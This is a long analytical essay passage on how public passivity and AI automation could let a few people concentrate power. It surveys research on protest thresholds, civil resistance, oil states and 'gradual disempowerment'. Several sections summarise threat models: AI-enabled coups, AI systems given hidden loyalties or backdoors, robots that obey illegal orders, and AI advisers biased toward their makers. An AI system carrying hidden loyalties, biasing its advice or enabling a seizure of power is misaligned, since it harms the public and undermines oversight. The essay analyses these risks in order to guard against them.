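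Cash may do more to change whom people support. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared households just above and just below the cut-off for an anti-poverty programme in Uruguay, and found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The evidence from Mexico is contested. Ana De La O found that villages which joined a cash programme early had higher turnout and voted more for the governing party, but Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera corrected errors in the data and found no effect on support for the party.

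All these payments went to part of a population, under elected governments, and most recipients could also earn a living. None of the experiments tested what happens when a whole country lives on payments its ruler can stop at will. People there might keep quiet for fear of losing the money, even if it had done little to make them content.

### How a small change can stop a large protest

The effects of television and cash are mostly small, but they can still matter. Whether a person joins a protest depends on how many others have joined, so small differences between people can lead to large differences in crowd size.

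*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before they will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a crowd of 100, someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 people are rioting, when the police are less likely to arrest any one of them.

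Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ by only one person.

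If a share *r* of the crowd has joined, the share in the next round is *F*(*r*), the proportion of people whose thresholds are *r* or lower. The crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Suppose thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 points. About 3% will act even if no one else does, which brings in people with slightly higher thresholds, and the process continues until almost everyone has joined. If the average rises to 27%, about 2% start and the protest stops growing at just under 4%.

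Comfort might raise thresholds by that much, but so might a new surveillance camera, since thresholds depend on the danger as well as the grievance. A shift of two points would be hard to detect in an opinion poll, and most of the people who stayed at home would still have been willing to march in a big enough crowd. A small rise in discontent can likewise lower thresholds enough to set off a protest that nobody expected. This may partly explain why East Germany's regime, which appeared stable in 1988, fell in 1989.

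Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and this makes protests harder to stop. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people occasionally act before their threshold was reached or fail to act afterwards, with an average error rate of about 3%. Their groups of 100 had an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, which Granovetter had identified as a tipping point. Only about a quarter of the protests spread to nearly everyone without the errors, but all of them did once errors were included, because a few people who acted early by mistake raised the number of protesters enough to reach other people's thresholds. Protests spread even faster in groups of 1,000 but remained unpredictable in groups of ten.

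That makes Granovetter's missing person less important in a large crowd, but there is still a tipping point. On a rough calculation, the same amount of randomness would carry the crowd with an average threshold of 27 past the point where it stalled, but the protest would stall again once the average reached about 30. The model is not evidence that comfort raises thresholds. But in the model, even a slight rise could have anything from a negligible to a decisive effect on protest, depending on how close people already are to acting.

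### The case for apathy

Some political scientists have argued that a fairly passive public is normal and even useful. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a method in which leaders compete for people's votes. He thought typical citizens reason much less carefully about politics than about their own business, because one vote hardly affects the outcome. He believed voters should choose a government and then let it govern, and he disapproved even of bombarding representatives with letters and telegrams between elections.

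*Voting* (1954), by Bernard Berelson, Paul Lazarsfeld and William McPhee, argued instead that democracy benefits from having some less interested voters. The three researchers had followed voters in Elmira, New York, through the 1948 presidential campaign. Many knew and cared little about the issues, yet American democracy was working tolerably well. The most interested voters were also the most partisan, and the researchers feared that a society made up entirely of such people would be too rigid to compromise. Less partisan voters gave politicians room to bargain and were readier to change sides when circumstances changed.

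This is a good answer to anyone who treats every uninterested voter as a sign of decline. But the political theorist Carole Pateman and other critics pointed out that inactive citizens are disproportionately poor and less educated, so a democracy can look stable partly because it ignores them. Pateman also argued that people learn to take part in politics by taking part in decisions, particularly at work. If so, apathy can reinforce itself, as Kant thought immaturity did.

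Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba offered a standard for telling harmless apathy from dangerous apathy in *The Civic Culture* (1963). They surveyed about 5,000 people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Mexico, and their questions included what people could do about an unjust law. In the healthier democracies, many more people believed they could influence the government than had ever tried. Almond and Verba thought this was enough to restrain politicians, who had to assume that a quiet public might become active if pushed too far.

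The threat of resistance restrains politicians only if people can notice when something has gone badly wrong, find one another and are willing to act, and if politicians believe that they would. A population could lose this capacity without any visible change in its everyday behaviour, because until something provokes them, people who can't mobilise look much like people who can but see no need to.

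### Is the public becoming passive?

Many people have responded to recent provocations by voting or protesting. About 52% of eligible Americans voted in the presidential election of 1996, about 66% in 2020 and about 64% in 2024. In October 2025, organisers counted nearly seven million people at the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump across the United States. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested in the streets, the police shot many of them, and the prime minister resigned within days of the ban. Like the householders of Marienberg, the protesters objected to losing their entertainment, although that was far from their only grievance.

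Voter turnout is less encouraging. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors elections, reports that average turnout worldwide fell from about 65% in 2008 to about 56% in 2023. Passivity could explain the fall, but so could disgust at the choices on offer or a belief that the result is fixed. The fall began long before chatbots. Marching on a Saturday in a country that mostly permits protest is also a weak test of willingness to resist, because it takes only a little willingness.

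People now organise against AI itself. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Local opponents helped block or delay $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that consumers have similar power, and cites OpenAI's decision to abandon its video generator Sora as an example of a company responding to commercial pressure. This is weaker evidence, because a company can drop an unprofitable product even if nobody boycotts it.

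The turnout, protest and survey figures stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover any effects of heavier AI use since then. But they make it hard to argue that two decades of smartphones and endless video had already pacified the public. The campaigns against data centres also had an unusual advantage, because a data centre needs land, water and electricity, and often the approval of a local council whose meetings anyone can attend. People who object to how a chatbot answers their neighbours' questions have no similar public meeting where they can raise their objections.

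## Why rulers have needed public cooperation, and how automation could end that need

The residents who blocked data centres could do so because a company needed their council's permission. Governments need far more from the people they rule, including growing food, paying taxes, keeping records and serving as soldiers. A government that treats those people badly enough weakens itself, which gives even a contented or badly informed public some protection. If machines did this work instead, the public would lose that protection, and a few people could accumulate power and keep it however alert the public was.

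### What rulers need from other people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned La Boétie's observation about tyrants into a general theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed the sources of a ruler's power: public belief in his right to command, people who obey him, their skills, their habits of mind, money and materials, and the ability to punish. Other people supply all of these. A president can't personally run the railways or read everyone's tax return, and even jailing strikers takes police officers, judges and guards, who could also refuse. Sharp thought people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest, duty or indifference, and that they can stop. He catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action, from mock funerals to mass withdrawals of bank deposits.

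The theory fits some rulers better than others. A ruler needs cooperation from enough people, but not necessarily from the people he mistreats. Colonists who wanted land rather than workers could drive the inhabitants off it, and the inhabitants had little cooperation to withhold.

Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, used rulers' dependence on their subjects to explain why some European states came to grant rights. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that rulers built states mainly to fight wars, which required money and men. Merchants could hide their wealth or move it to another city, so rulers who wanted a share had to bargain with them, often through a parliament. Many rulers hired mercenaries until around the time of the French Revolution, then turned to mass armies of their own subjects. This gave ordinary people bargaining power, and over the next century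 or so many of them won votes, schools and pensions.

But a ruler who needs people can still treat them badly. Russia's tsars needed peasants to farm and fight, and got them by letting landlords hold them as serfs. Being needed helps people much more when they can organise, leave or hide their money than when a ruler can simply compel them.

### How often refusal works

Sharp worked mostly from individual cases, whereas *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth thought that more people are willing to join an unarmed campaign, and that soldiers and officials find it easier to side with protesters who aren't trying to kill them.

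In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019. A campaign counted as a success if it brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak. The table shows what happened to the 565 campaigns that had ended.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

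The cooperation of soldiers and police matters a great deal. Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that when a government cracked down violently, large-scale refusals within its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a profile of Chenoweth, describes one such refusal in Belgrade in 2000, when police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on the crowd. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin there.

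Refusals by people outside the security forces can be enough, though. Security forces defected in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth found, contrary to their expectations, that nonviolent methods did not make defections significantly more likely. In South Africa, many white business owners began to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, important groups outside the army stopped cooperating with the regime.

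The data probably make peaceful resistance look more successful than it is, because movements that a government crushes in their first week seldom get into the history books. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this and asked experts to point out failures they had missed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and report that it misstated some results, and that others disappear after modest changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for thinking peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they don't claim that peaceful methods backfire. If they are right, activists lose an argument for staying peaceful. Sharp's theory of power is less affected, since it requires only that rulers get into trouble when enough people stop cooperating.

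Refusing to cooperate has also been working less often. About 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010, and the success rate of armed campaigns fell to 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. That failure rate is higher than the campaign figures imply, presumably because the lab counts a narrower group of movements or sets a stricter standard for success.

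In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers had come to rely on marches, which are easy to arrange online, and neglected strikes, which do more damage. More than half of the movements also had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gave governments an excuse for harsher repression. Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) similarly argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that movements have mistaken visibility for leverage.

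By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth put more weight on a fall in defections, especially among security forces. Governments now train soldiers and police not to sympathise with crowds, and purge officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in outsiders who have no relatives among the protesters, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops and Kazakhstan with Russian ones. These methods don't require artificial intelligence, but they show that rulers understand which people they depend on and will make an effort to replace them.

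Rulers don't always survive mass protests. *Protest and change in an undemocratic moment*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, lists recent youth-led protests that toppled governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar. In Madagascar, an elite army unit sided with the protesters in October 2025 and the president fled. A colonel from that unit then took power.

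### The 3.5% rule

A government can survive even when 3.5% of the population joins a campaign at its peak, although many activists believe otherwise. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people. Chenoweth, who made the figure famous in a 2013 talk, warns in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that it describes past campaigns and guarantees nothing about future ones. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%, and Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed despite reaching more than 6%.

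Reaching 3.5% is probably more a symptom of a movement's strength than a cause of its success. A movement that can bring out that share of a country has usually spent years organising, and has sympathisers among the port workers, tax officials and police officers who stayed at home. In a country that didn't need anyone's work, the same number of people could protest without stopping anything.

Bahrain's Sunni monarchy needed very little from the mostly Shia protesters it faced. It had staffed its security forces largely with other Sunnis, including many foreigners. Harvard Magazine names Brunei as a second country where the 3.5% rule failed. Both are small monarchies that have relied largely on oil and gas.

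### What happens when oil pays for the state

Two monarchies are too few to establish a pattern, but political scientists have studied many more countries that depend on oil revenue. They call a government a rentier state if it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens' work. Oil takes few workers to produce, and a ruler can hire them from abroad. If states become less accountable when they need their citizens less, the effect should be visible in these countries.

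Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic than otherwise similar countries, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous public spending made people less insistent on a say in government; oil money paid for stronger security forces; and oil wealth did not bring the education and new kinds of jobs that usually come with growth and help people organise.

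Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to this way of comparing countries in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia, for example, is an undemocratic oil producer, but it was undemocratic before it had oil. They followed the same countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and in some tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

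Ross replied in a 2014 paper with Jørgen Juel Andersen. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from many countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. An average over two centuries hides any effect that started only then. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely from about 1980. This reply is convincing because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, but it supports only the limited conclusion that oil income helps existing autocrats survive. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

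Oil states still depend on people, sometimes on very few of them. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut the country's output by well over half, which helped bring down the Shah. Rulers of oil states also need soldiers, police officers and clerks as much as other rulers do, though a government with capable enough AI might not need them.

### How states could stop needing their citizens

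*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could leave every state needing its people as little as an oil monarchy does, and eventually even less. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also influence them without trying, because institutions have always needed people to run. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. For the state, the argument concerns taxes, security forces and the law, and the paper also applies it to the economy and culture.

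Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so a government that wants revenue has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from AI companies. A crackdown that cuts workers' output by a tenth would reduce its revenue by about 8%. If the shares were reversed, it would lose about 2%, and could afford the crackdown much more easily.

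Schooling fits this account less well. Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist they cite for this, argues that many governments expanded primary schools after violent unrest in order to teach obedience. This suggests that a state may try to pacify its people even when it needs their cooperation.

Security forces restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Their members can refuse an order, as the Belgrade police did. And if a government does too much harm to the communities it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Armed machines wouldn't be recruited from any community. AI surveillance could also let a government find and stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

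In law, the restraint comes from officials who interpret rules and can notice when one produces an absurd result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, a computer spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with their benefit claims, and sent out debt notices that officials no longer checked properly. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe. The software did only simple arithmetic, and people could still take the government to court, which helped end the scheme. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage in which AI systems also draft the laws and help decide the cases, and the laws become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

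Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, but their share of influence shrinks. If an economy grows tenfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 60% to 12%, people become twice as rich but have a fifth of their former share. Crime might be low and public services excellent. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law says. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic freedoms or necessities. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or a state might treat human decisions as a security risk and keep people out of government altogether.

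Either outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company replaces its staff with machines because a rival has done so and cut its prices. A ministry automates its caseworkers' jobs to save money, and an army buys autonomous drones because a neighbouring army has them. Each decision is defensible, and anyone who refuses to automate falls behind.

Obvious remedies can make people more dependent on the state. If AI takes people's wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on the government for their income when it no longer needed their cooperation, which would give it more leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of public influence.

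Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger on why people might lose influence than on how much they would lose or how fast. Oil states are the closest precedent, and their governments' independence from citizens has had real but uneven effects. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and of large business decisions.

### Staff who would never refuse

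Someone could also use automation to seize power on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the same fact as Sharp's theory, that even dictators rely on other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade officers to join him and hope that their troops will obey. Forethought warns that AI could make this persuasion unnecessary.

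The report describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which might spread if those systems helped build later ones for the army or government. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons far better than their opponents.

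In one of its scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots during a crisis with a rival power, before anyone is plotting a coup. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first if the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal and could enable a coup.

Replacing even part of an army with obedient machines could be enough for a coup. Suppose a coup needs 60 of every 100 soldiers to obey, but only 40 would. If machines took 34 of the 100 places at random, about 26 of the remaining 66 soldiers would obey, bringing the total to 60. In general, if a share *q* of the force must obey and a share *p* of the soldiers would, machines have to fill a share (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the places. A leader who knew which soldiers would refuse could replace only those, and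 would need 20 machines. This calculation ignores the possibility that soldiers who refuse might fight the machines. On the other hand, Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

After a coup, a general strike might achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace his accomplices with AI, whereas La Boétie's tyrant had to let thousands of people profit from his rule, and any of them might turn on him.

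Machines don't have to be this obedient. Human soldiers often follow terrible orders, as Chinese troops did around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a machine that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. In its April 2025 report, Forethought recommends building systems that follow the law, checking them for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and making sure no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while seizing power. It also stresses that all three dangers require AI far more capable than what existed when the report was published.

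### Cameras and protest in China

Some earlier evidence comes from facial recognition, which helps a government watch people with fewer officers. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched Chinese police contracts for facial recognition with news records of unrest. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras the following quarter.

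The four economists then tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Police bought the technology where they expected trouble, so comparing areas with and without it would have been misleading. The economists instead used the weather as a natural test, since people are more likely to protest on fine days than in a downpour. Good weather brought less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

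This is decent evidence that surveillance suppresses protest, but not proof. Areas that bought facial recognition may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, and news reports miss many small protests. China's government also remained vulnerable to mass protest despite the cameras. In November 2022, people in several large cities protested against its strict Covid rules, and the government abandoned most of the rules within weeks.

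Facial recognition mostly makes protest more dangerous for the individual, because the police can find people afterwards, but it still takes officers to arrest them. Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with police contracts later developed more new software, including products for ordinary customers. An autocracy that buys tools of control may therefore strengthen its AI industry, which could help fund the government later.

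### Where the lost influence would go

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critic's rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that AI systems would gain it. It argues that if AI does the work and can't own property, the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Even if AI systems earned wages, a government could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Political power would likewise stay with the people who hold high office.

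On this view, it would be difficult to disempower everyone, including the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems did what these people wanted, truthful AI advisers could warn them before they lost control. They would have every reason to agree on a way to prevent it, and they are few enough to do so. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

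In the same notes, the critic also tries to make the opposite case. If there were about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, agreement would be much harder. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and might adopt beliefs that excuse giving machines more control. People who insisted on honest advice would fall behind those who didn't. The critic found this story more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

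The dispute may not matter much to an ordinary citizen, because a small group of owners and officials who no longer need the public is still a concentration of power, even if no machine ever gives an order. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because rules about who owns and commands AI systems could restrain people but would do little if the systems were in control.

Citizens would also keep their legal powers at first. Retired people in rich democracies pay little tax on wages, can't go on strike and don't serve in the army, yet governments are notoriously afraid of cutting their pensions. Their votes seem to protect them even though nobody needs their work, which is probably the best objection to the claim that losing economic leverage means losing political influence. But workers also have a reason to defend pensions, because they expect to retire one day, and pensioners' votes count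 because officials and soldiers accept the result of an election. If those officials and soldiers were machines, votes would count only if the machines were instructed to accept the result. Taking the vote away would at least be visible, so people would have something definite to oppose.

The owners of AI may stay accountable too. Their companies need chips, electricity, customers and courts to enforce their contracts, and governments can tax them, regulate them or break them up. Rival companies also have an interest in exposing one another's misconduct. These checks could restrain owners for a long time, but they protect the public less if the government supervising the companies no longer needs the public's cooperation.

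The critic also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem should become easier to understand as it develops and people could use better AI to help solve it, whereas a coup might leave no time to respond. Some handovers would be improvements, since officials can be selfish and incompetent. Waiting is reasonable if the problem stays reversible. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, because companies that profit from automation can spend their growing wealth on influencing the laws and opinions that might otherwise have restrained them.

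### How much governments still depend on people

As of late 2026, governments still get most of what they need from people. Personal income tax and social security contributions supplied almost half of the tax revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Corporate income tax supplied about an eighth, and most of the rest came from taxes on what people buy and own. AI profits would have to grow enormously, or wages collapse, before governments could stop depending on people's jobs for revenue.

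Governments also employ nearly one in five workers in those countries. AI systems help many of them draft letters and sort applications, which is far short of replacing a ministry. Albania announced an AI "minister" for public procurement in September 2025, but the decree behind it made the prime minister responsible for the system.

War has changed faster, and by common estimates drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025. Both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and Ukraine struggled to find enough. Drone units need pilots, mechanics and drivers, and soldiers have to hold territory. Forethought's scenarios depend on machines that can do all these jobs.

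Governments are unlikely to stop needing all groups of people at the same time. A tax office might manage with a few clerks long before an army could do without infantry. The soldiers would then have more leverage than anyone else in the country, and they might use it for their own benefit, as the officers in Madagascar did.

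## How public passivity and concentrated power could reinforce each other

While governments still depend on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, those people can stop a few owners or officials from ending that dependence. They could vote for limits on automated weapons, for example, or for a government that would break up an overly powerful AI company. A passive public is less likely to do either, which could help power concentrate. Once people have lost their leverage, they could become even more passive, because protest no longer achieves much.

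### Three routes to concentrated power

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small number of people could come to make all the important decisions about the future. She thinks some combination of three processes could bring this about. People could use AI to grab power over a government or a company, as in the coups described in the Forethought report she co-wrote. Economic forces could make some people so rich that they can easily influence or bypass institutions. Epistemic interference could leave most people unable to understand what is happening or to coordinate against it.

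Part of the economic process is the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to look after everyone else. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar considered why oil had not spoiled Norway's democracy. Norway's institutions were already strong, but the country may also depend less on oil than the Gulf states do. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 70% of theirs. If the degree of dependence is what matters, good institutions may offer little protection once nearly all revenue comes from AI. More speculatively, one company or country could outgrow the others until it held over 99% of the world's resources, or claim resources in space before anyone else could reach them.

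Each process makes the others easier. Money buys political influence, which helps with a power grab, and whoever seizes a government gains money and control over information. As Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarises it, economic disempowerment weakens resistance and confusion stops people from noticing, which leaves an opening for a power grab. Hadshar's colleague Tom Davidson considers power grabs more central than Hadshar does. She suspects they would often come at the end of a long and messy process, when the world already looked very different.

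### How people could lose track of events

Hadshar divides epistemic interference into secrecy, speed, biased advisers and persuasion campaigns. Some of it would be deliberate, but much could happen without anyone planning it.

Companies and governments that want more power have an obvious reason to be secretive. They may also have a legitimate reason, since describing what an AI system can do might reveal sensitive technical information. So outsiders might not know who has the best models or what deals their owners have made. Even people who knew some of this might struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power.

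Whoever has the best AI could investigate complicated questions faster than everyone else. Today, a billionaire has to hire people to investigate such a question and wait for them to finish. With enough computing power, the same billionaire could run millions of copies of an AI system at once, while everyone else used a weaker public version.

People who can't keep up would need AI advisers to tell them what deserves attention. These advisers could favour the companies that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody checked whether their training had skewed them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also predicts that people will rely on AI as a critical intermediary for information, and warns that AI agents could spread the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. Someone who asked three advisers might then get the same slant from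 all three and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Persuasion campaigns could target the public or a few officials. Hadshar imagines an AI-powered campaign that studies each member of Congress and offers them money and very capable help with re-election. Such an offer could work without changing a politician's opinions. The evidence on persuading the public is mixed. Open argument by AI changes people's opinions, but most of the change fades, and eight weeks of covert argument had almost no effect. Hadshar says it isn't yet clear how powerful these techniques will be.

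Her article combines all four in a fictional story. The US government places AI development under a classified council, and a company called Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. In the early 2030s, the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox a combined 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, most of which run on models from Apex or Paradox, hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

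This scenario doesn't require anyone to be lazy or content. The president tries to act but gets bad advice, and the citizens make the effort to ask. Secrecy and speed can make people politically ineffective even if they are paying close attention. But the scenario does require that people accept what they are told, and that no rival has both systems good enough to expose the bias and a reason to publish its findings.

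Qureshi objected that people don't trust AI very much, and would surely expect ChatGPT to be biased about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead formed habits about which parts to believe. If AI advisers became outrageously biased, people might abandon them and escape the worst outcomes. She worries more about a moderate bias, which would do harm without giving people enough reason to collectively stop using the advisers.

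Hadshar's article concludes that epistemic interference probably wouldn't lead to extreme power concentration by itself. This seems right, because confused people still drive trains and pay taxes, so a ruler who has fooled them still needs them. Epistemic interference would mainly stop people from preventing the other two processes. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post introducing the article, Hadshar suggests that such interference could have an "early-ish point of no return", since people who have lost the ability to make sense of events will probably lose the other contests as well. She found surprisingly little analysis of how this would happen in practice. The subject has since had more attention, for example in *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by thirty researchers on threats to people's collective ability to reason and form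 accurate beliefs.

### An election with better benefits and fewer choices

In the interview, Qureshi found it hard to believe that Americans would let anyone take away political rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that people would probably keep the vote, but described a future in which voting no longer had much effect.

In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates are people those companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and everyone's income depends on the state. The candidate who offers the best benefits wins, and voters are happy with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe, including about whether AI systems deserve rights.

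Passivity explains why nobody objects. Voters can still legally change the government, but they use that power to raise their incomes and ignore who chooses the candidates. They needn't be apathetic. Hadshar imagines voters who campaign hard for better benefits, or for the rights of the AI systems they are dating, but never think to ask for stronger courts. These voters would look politically active in turnout surveys.

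Objecting would achieve little because the voters would have lost their leverage. Suppose they change their minds and demand open nominations. They can't strike, because they have no jobs, and they can't withhold taxes on wages they don't earn. Every candidate on the ballot already has the companies' approval. If the voters still ran the ports and power stations, the oligarchs would have to take the demand seriously, however long the voters had been passive.

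The least supported step is the assumption that voters would be content. In the experiments on cash payments, regular money did not make recipients less politically active, although the experiments didn't test a whole country living on benefits. This is a reason to doubt that generous payments alone would keep voters from asking who was in charge.

### A model of willingness and leverage

A simple model can illustrate how the two conditions combine, though its values are not estimates. Let *W* be the public's willingness to resist and *L* its leverage, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the chance of effective resistance is *W* × *L*. If a power grab succeeds whenever resistance fails, its chance of success is 1 − *W* × *L*.

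| Leverage | Willingness | Effective resistance | Power grab succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 97% |

Halving the public's willingness to resist raises the chance of a successful power grab by 24 percentage points when the public has high leverage, but by only 3 points when its leverage is low. Passivity therefore matters most while people still have something to withhold, before automation advances so far that even a furious public can't do much.

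The model can also show how passivity leads to lost leverage. Suppose the government first tries to automate its army, and the public has the same chance of stopping this as of stopping a power grab. If the public fails to stop automation, its leverage drops from 0.8 to 0.1 before the power grab begins. With willingness at 0.6 throughout, the power grab succeeds about 74% of the time, and with willingness at 0.3 throughout, it succeeds about 92% of the time. If willingness is 0.3 during the dispute over automation but recovers to 0.6 before the power grab, regardless of who won the dispute, the power grab succeeds about 84% of the time, so the recovery closes less than half of the gap between 92% and 74%.

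Hadshar thinks epistemic interference could matter more in a slower AI transition, because influence over what people believe takes time to turn into power. If AI improved extremely fast, a company might build a secret robot army before the public's beliefs made any difference.

The model is simplified in several ways. It treats willingness and leverage as independent, but people who lose their jobs may become angrier, or may give up because they see no way to win. It has no term for whether people notice the power grab. If only half of them did, this could weaken resistance as much as halving willingness. It also assumes that resistance grows smoothly with willingness, whereas in Granovetter's crowds a tiny change could decide whether a protest spread. The model doesn't count power grabs that nobody attempts for fear of the public. If passivity encourages more attempts, it does more harm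 than the table shows. In Hadshar's election scenario, there may also be no single day on which anyone grabs power, so people would have no obvious moment to resist.

### Could machines make public passivity irrelevant?

A group that commands enough automated soldiers doesn't need a passive public to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take control of an AI-run military, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyberattack. None of them requires a contented or gullible population. Similarly, in the bottom rows of the table, where leverage is 0.1, the power grab nearly always succeeds whatever people want.

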